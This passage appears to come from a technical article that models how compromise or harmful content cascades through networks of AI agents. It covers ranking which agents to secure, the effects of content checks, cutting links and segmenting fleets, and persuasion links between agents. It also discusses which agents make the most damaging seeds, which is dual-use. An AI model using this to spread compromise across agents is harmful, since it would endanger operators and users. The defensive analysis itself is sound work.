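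Torres and colleagues attribute the zero effect of removing the top-ranked intersection to its position outside the 2-core, where removing a node never changes λ_B. Localisation is another possible explanation, especially for the result across all 100 intersections. If the leading eigenvector has nearly all its weight in one dense district, removing a busy junction elsewhere will have almost no effect on λ_B, even if the junction belongs to many loops. Localisation in an agent system would likewise limit the ranking to a small dense core. An operator who wants to protect the other agents could rank them with the spread-out eigenvector described earlier, although Martin and colleagues proposed it for estimating the threshold, not for ranking.

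The best-known ranking of agents is collective influence. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, look for the smallest set of nodes whose removal destroys the giant component. They do this by lowering the leading eigenvalue of B, with the removed nodes' entries set to zero, until it reaches 1. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so they remove one node at a time, always the one with the highest score:

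collective influence of i = (k_i − 1) × (sum of k_j − 1 over every node j exactly ℓ steps from i).

Here k is a node's number of links, and ℓ is a radius the user chooses. With ℓ = 0, the ranking is the same as ranking by degree. A larger radius can favour what Morone and Makse call "weak nodes", which have few links but are surrounded by hubs.

Suppose a broker agent links three orchestrators, each of which also has nine workers. With a radius of 1, the broker scores 2 × 27 = 54 and each orchestrator scores 9 × 2 = 18. With a radius of 2, the broker scores 0 and each orchestrator scores 162. With a radius of 3, every agent scores 0, which is consistent with the graph having no loops and a λ_B of 0. In a small system, the ranking can depend entirely on the radius.

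On a Twitter network, other fast methods needed about 50% more removals than collective influence. Later methods have improved on it. In a random graph with mean degree 3.5, *Network dismantling* (2016) broke up the giant component by removing 17.8% of the nodes, compared with 20.6% for collective influence. *Network dismantling* also found that many different sets of nodes work almost equally well, so a node's importance depends on which others are removed.

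*Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on graphs closer in size to agent systems, including generated graphs of 100 to 800 nodes. Collective influence and spectral methods did consistently well, while ranking by the adjacency eigenvector did no better than removing nodes at random.

These methods are stricter than most operators need, because they are designed to break up the graph even if every link transmits. With p = 0.3, an operator only needs to lower λ_B below 3.3, and so can stop removing agents much earlier. The methods can also remove agents to break the wrong loops. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) points out that short loops inside a dense cluster contribute little to long-range connections, while long loops between clusters hold the network together.

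### The orchestrator that the ranking misses

An orchestrator whose workers have no other links adds nothing to λ_B, as the earlier star calculation showed. The ranking therefore gives it a score of zero even when it is part of a larger system.

Suppose four agents all talk to one another, and one of them also talks to an orchestrator with 20 workers. Then λ_B is 2, and pλ_B is 0.8 when p = 0.4. The table shows the effect of securing one agent so that it can't be compromised. With no agent secured, a randomly chosen seed agent leads to 5.2 compromised agents on average.

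| Agent | Links | λ_B if secured | Expected reach if it is the seed | Average reach from the other agents if it is secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 21 | 2 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| Team member linked to the orchestrator | 4 | 1 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Each other team member | 3 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Each worker | 1 | 2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Securing any of the four team members halves λ_B but hardly changes the average damage. Securing the orchestrator reduces the average damage by three quarters, yet λ_B stays at 2. X-degree also gives the orchestrator a score of zero, because only one of its neighbours has any other link. Collective influence with a radius of 1 does better but still ranks the orchestrator second, with a score of 60 against 78 for the team member linked to it, whereas degree correctly ranks the orchestrator first in this example.

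The operator should therefore pair the ranking with the number of agents that each seed is expected to compromise, which the coin-flip simulation described earlier estimates. Counting the agents that a seed could reach is useful in a one-way pipeline, but in a connected system with two-way links every seed can reach every other agent. For a few dozen agents, the operator can also repeat the simulation with each agent secured in turn, as in the last column, and protect the agent that reduces the damage most. Agents with many links also deserve attention because committed attackers need fewer agents if they hold these hubs.

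Which agents to protect and which would spread the most as seeds are separate questions. Morone and Makse present the nodes they select as the best both for stopping spread and for starting it. According to *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017), the two problems match exactly for a threshold model in which an agent with k neighbours adopts the content once k − 1 of them have. This threshold model is very different from the coin-flip model.

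*Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks* (Radicchi and Castellano, 2016) tested the claim under the coin-flip model on 51 real networks. The best nodes to remove were poor seeds, often worse than the same number of random nodes. Degree was generally a better guide to good seeds than collective influence. The best set of seeds was similar for p below and at the threshold but very different above it, so no ranking based on the graph alone can identify the most dangerous seeds at every p. These results concern groups of seeds used together, which may differ from the agents that are most dangerous alone.

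### Checking, cutting and splitting

An operator can lower p by checking content, remove links, or divide the system into segments that do not communicate. The table compares these three options in a large random graph where every agent has six neighbours and p is 0.3.

| Change | λ_B | p | R | Chance that a random seed starts a large cascade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 75% | A large cascade reaches 75% of agents |
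| Checks stop half of all transmissions | 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.6 agents compromised on average |
| Each agent keeps four neighbours | 3 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0 | 13 agents compromised on average |
| Ten separate segments, six neighbours each | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 75% | A large cascade reaches 7.5% of agents |

Deleting links at random has the same effect on R as lowering p by the same fraction. Deleting a third of the links at random would bring R down to 1.0. Deleting a third so that every agent keeps exactly four neighbours would bring R down to 0.9, because no agent would have more links than the rest.

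Checks have the advantage that correct messages can still get through. In the model by Niu and colleagues, verification can give an agent the correct information before the false claim arrives, make the agent reject the claim before passing it on, or correct an agent that is already spreading it. These effects multiply, so R halves if verification halves the share of susceptible agents, the chance of adoption or the time an agent spends spreading the claim. If the operator can run only a few checks, the shares of R show where they would lower R most. Switching some agents to a model that resists the content also lowers p on the links into those agents.

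Splitting the system doesn't lower R, so an operator who looks only at the eigenvalue would see no benefit. The same problem arises in a smaller system of two teams of eight joined by a single link. Deleting that link lowers λ_B only from 6.14 to 6, but it confines any cascade to the team where it starts.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much dividing a fleet of finance agents into segments limits a cascade, using the independent cascade model on a random graph. With R = 2, a large cascade reaches 80% of an undivided fleet. If the fleet is divided into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal segments, a cascade from a single seed reaches at most 40%, 20%, 10% or 5% of it, respectively. An attacker who can plant content in every segment can still reach 80% of the fleet, so the protection depends on how many seeds the attacker can plant.

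The segments must also cover every route between agents. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared tools and credentials, from persuasion links, through which one agent can persuade another. If the technical links have an R of 0.8 and the persuasion links an R of 0.4, an operator who checks only one kind will find no danger. Together they have an R of 1.2, and a large cascade reaches 31% of the fleet. This assumes that an agent compromised by either route can pass the compromise on by both. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, no large cascade occurs. If the persuasion links alone have an R of 1.5 and the operator splits only the technical links, a large cascade reaches at least 58% of the fleet, however many segments there are.

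For persuasion, Nagaraj and Lee suggest two controls that lower p without cutting links. Agents can track where each instruction came from, so they can tell their own user's instructions from a peer's text. The system can also ensure a peer's request never carries the user's permissions.

### What fewer links cost

With fewer links, each agent sees fewer answers to compare with its own. Niu and colleagues formalize this drawback in a theorem based on the majority vote described earlier.

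In the example of 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach a target of 90%. With its own vote included, the majority of 17 votes is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.7% for 15 votes. A sixteenth vote would not improve accuracy, because it can only create or break ties.

The leading adjacency eigenvalue λ_A is at least the average number of neighbours. If every agent has at least 16 neighbours, then λ_A is at least 16, and pλ_A, the factor that Niu and colleagues use for R, is at least 16p. When p is 1/16 (about 6%) or more, no graph can meet the accuracy target and keep this factor below 1. When p is smaller, a graph in which every agent has exactly 16 neighbours does both, with the lowest possible factor.

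At p = 0.02, even a team where every agent talks to every other agent stays below the threshold, so the operator can choose the graph for accuracy alone. At p = 0.08, no graph meets both requirements, but a check that stops a quarter of transmissions lowers p to 0.06. With 16 neighbours per agent, this brings the factor to 0.96 without the operator removing any links.

The theorem assumes independent answers, which probably makes links look more useful than they are. With the average error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between models, 17 votes count as only about 2.3 independent ones by the formula given earlier, and three independent votes would be right only 72% of the time. Agents with correlated answers might never reach 90% accuracy by voting, while every extra link would still give harmful content another route.

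The accuracy target also limits how finely an operator can divide the system. An agent with 16 neighbours needs a segment of at least 17 agents, so a system of 32 can't be divided at all. A system of 340 can be divided into 20 segments of 17, with every agent linked to all the others in its segment. At p = 0.08, pλ_B is 1.2 for both this divided system and a single random graph with 16 neighbours per agent. A large cascade would reach about 35% of the agents in the random graph, while a single seed in the divided system can't compromise more than its own segment, which is 5% of the agents.
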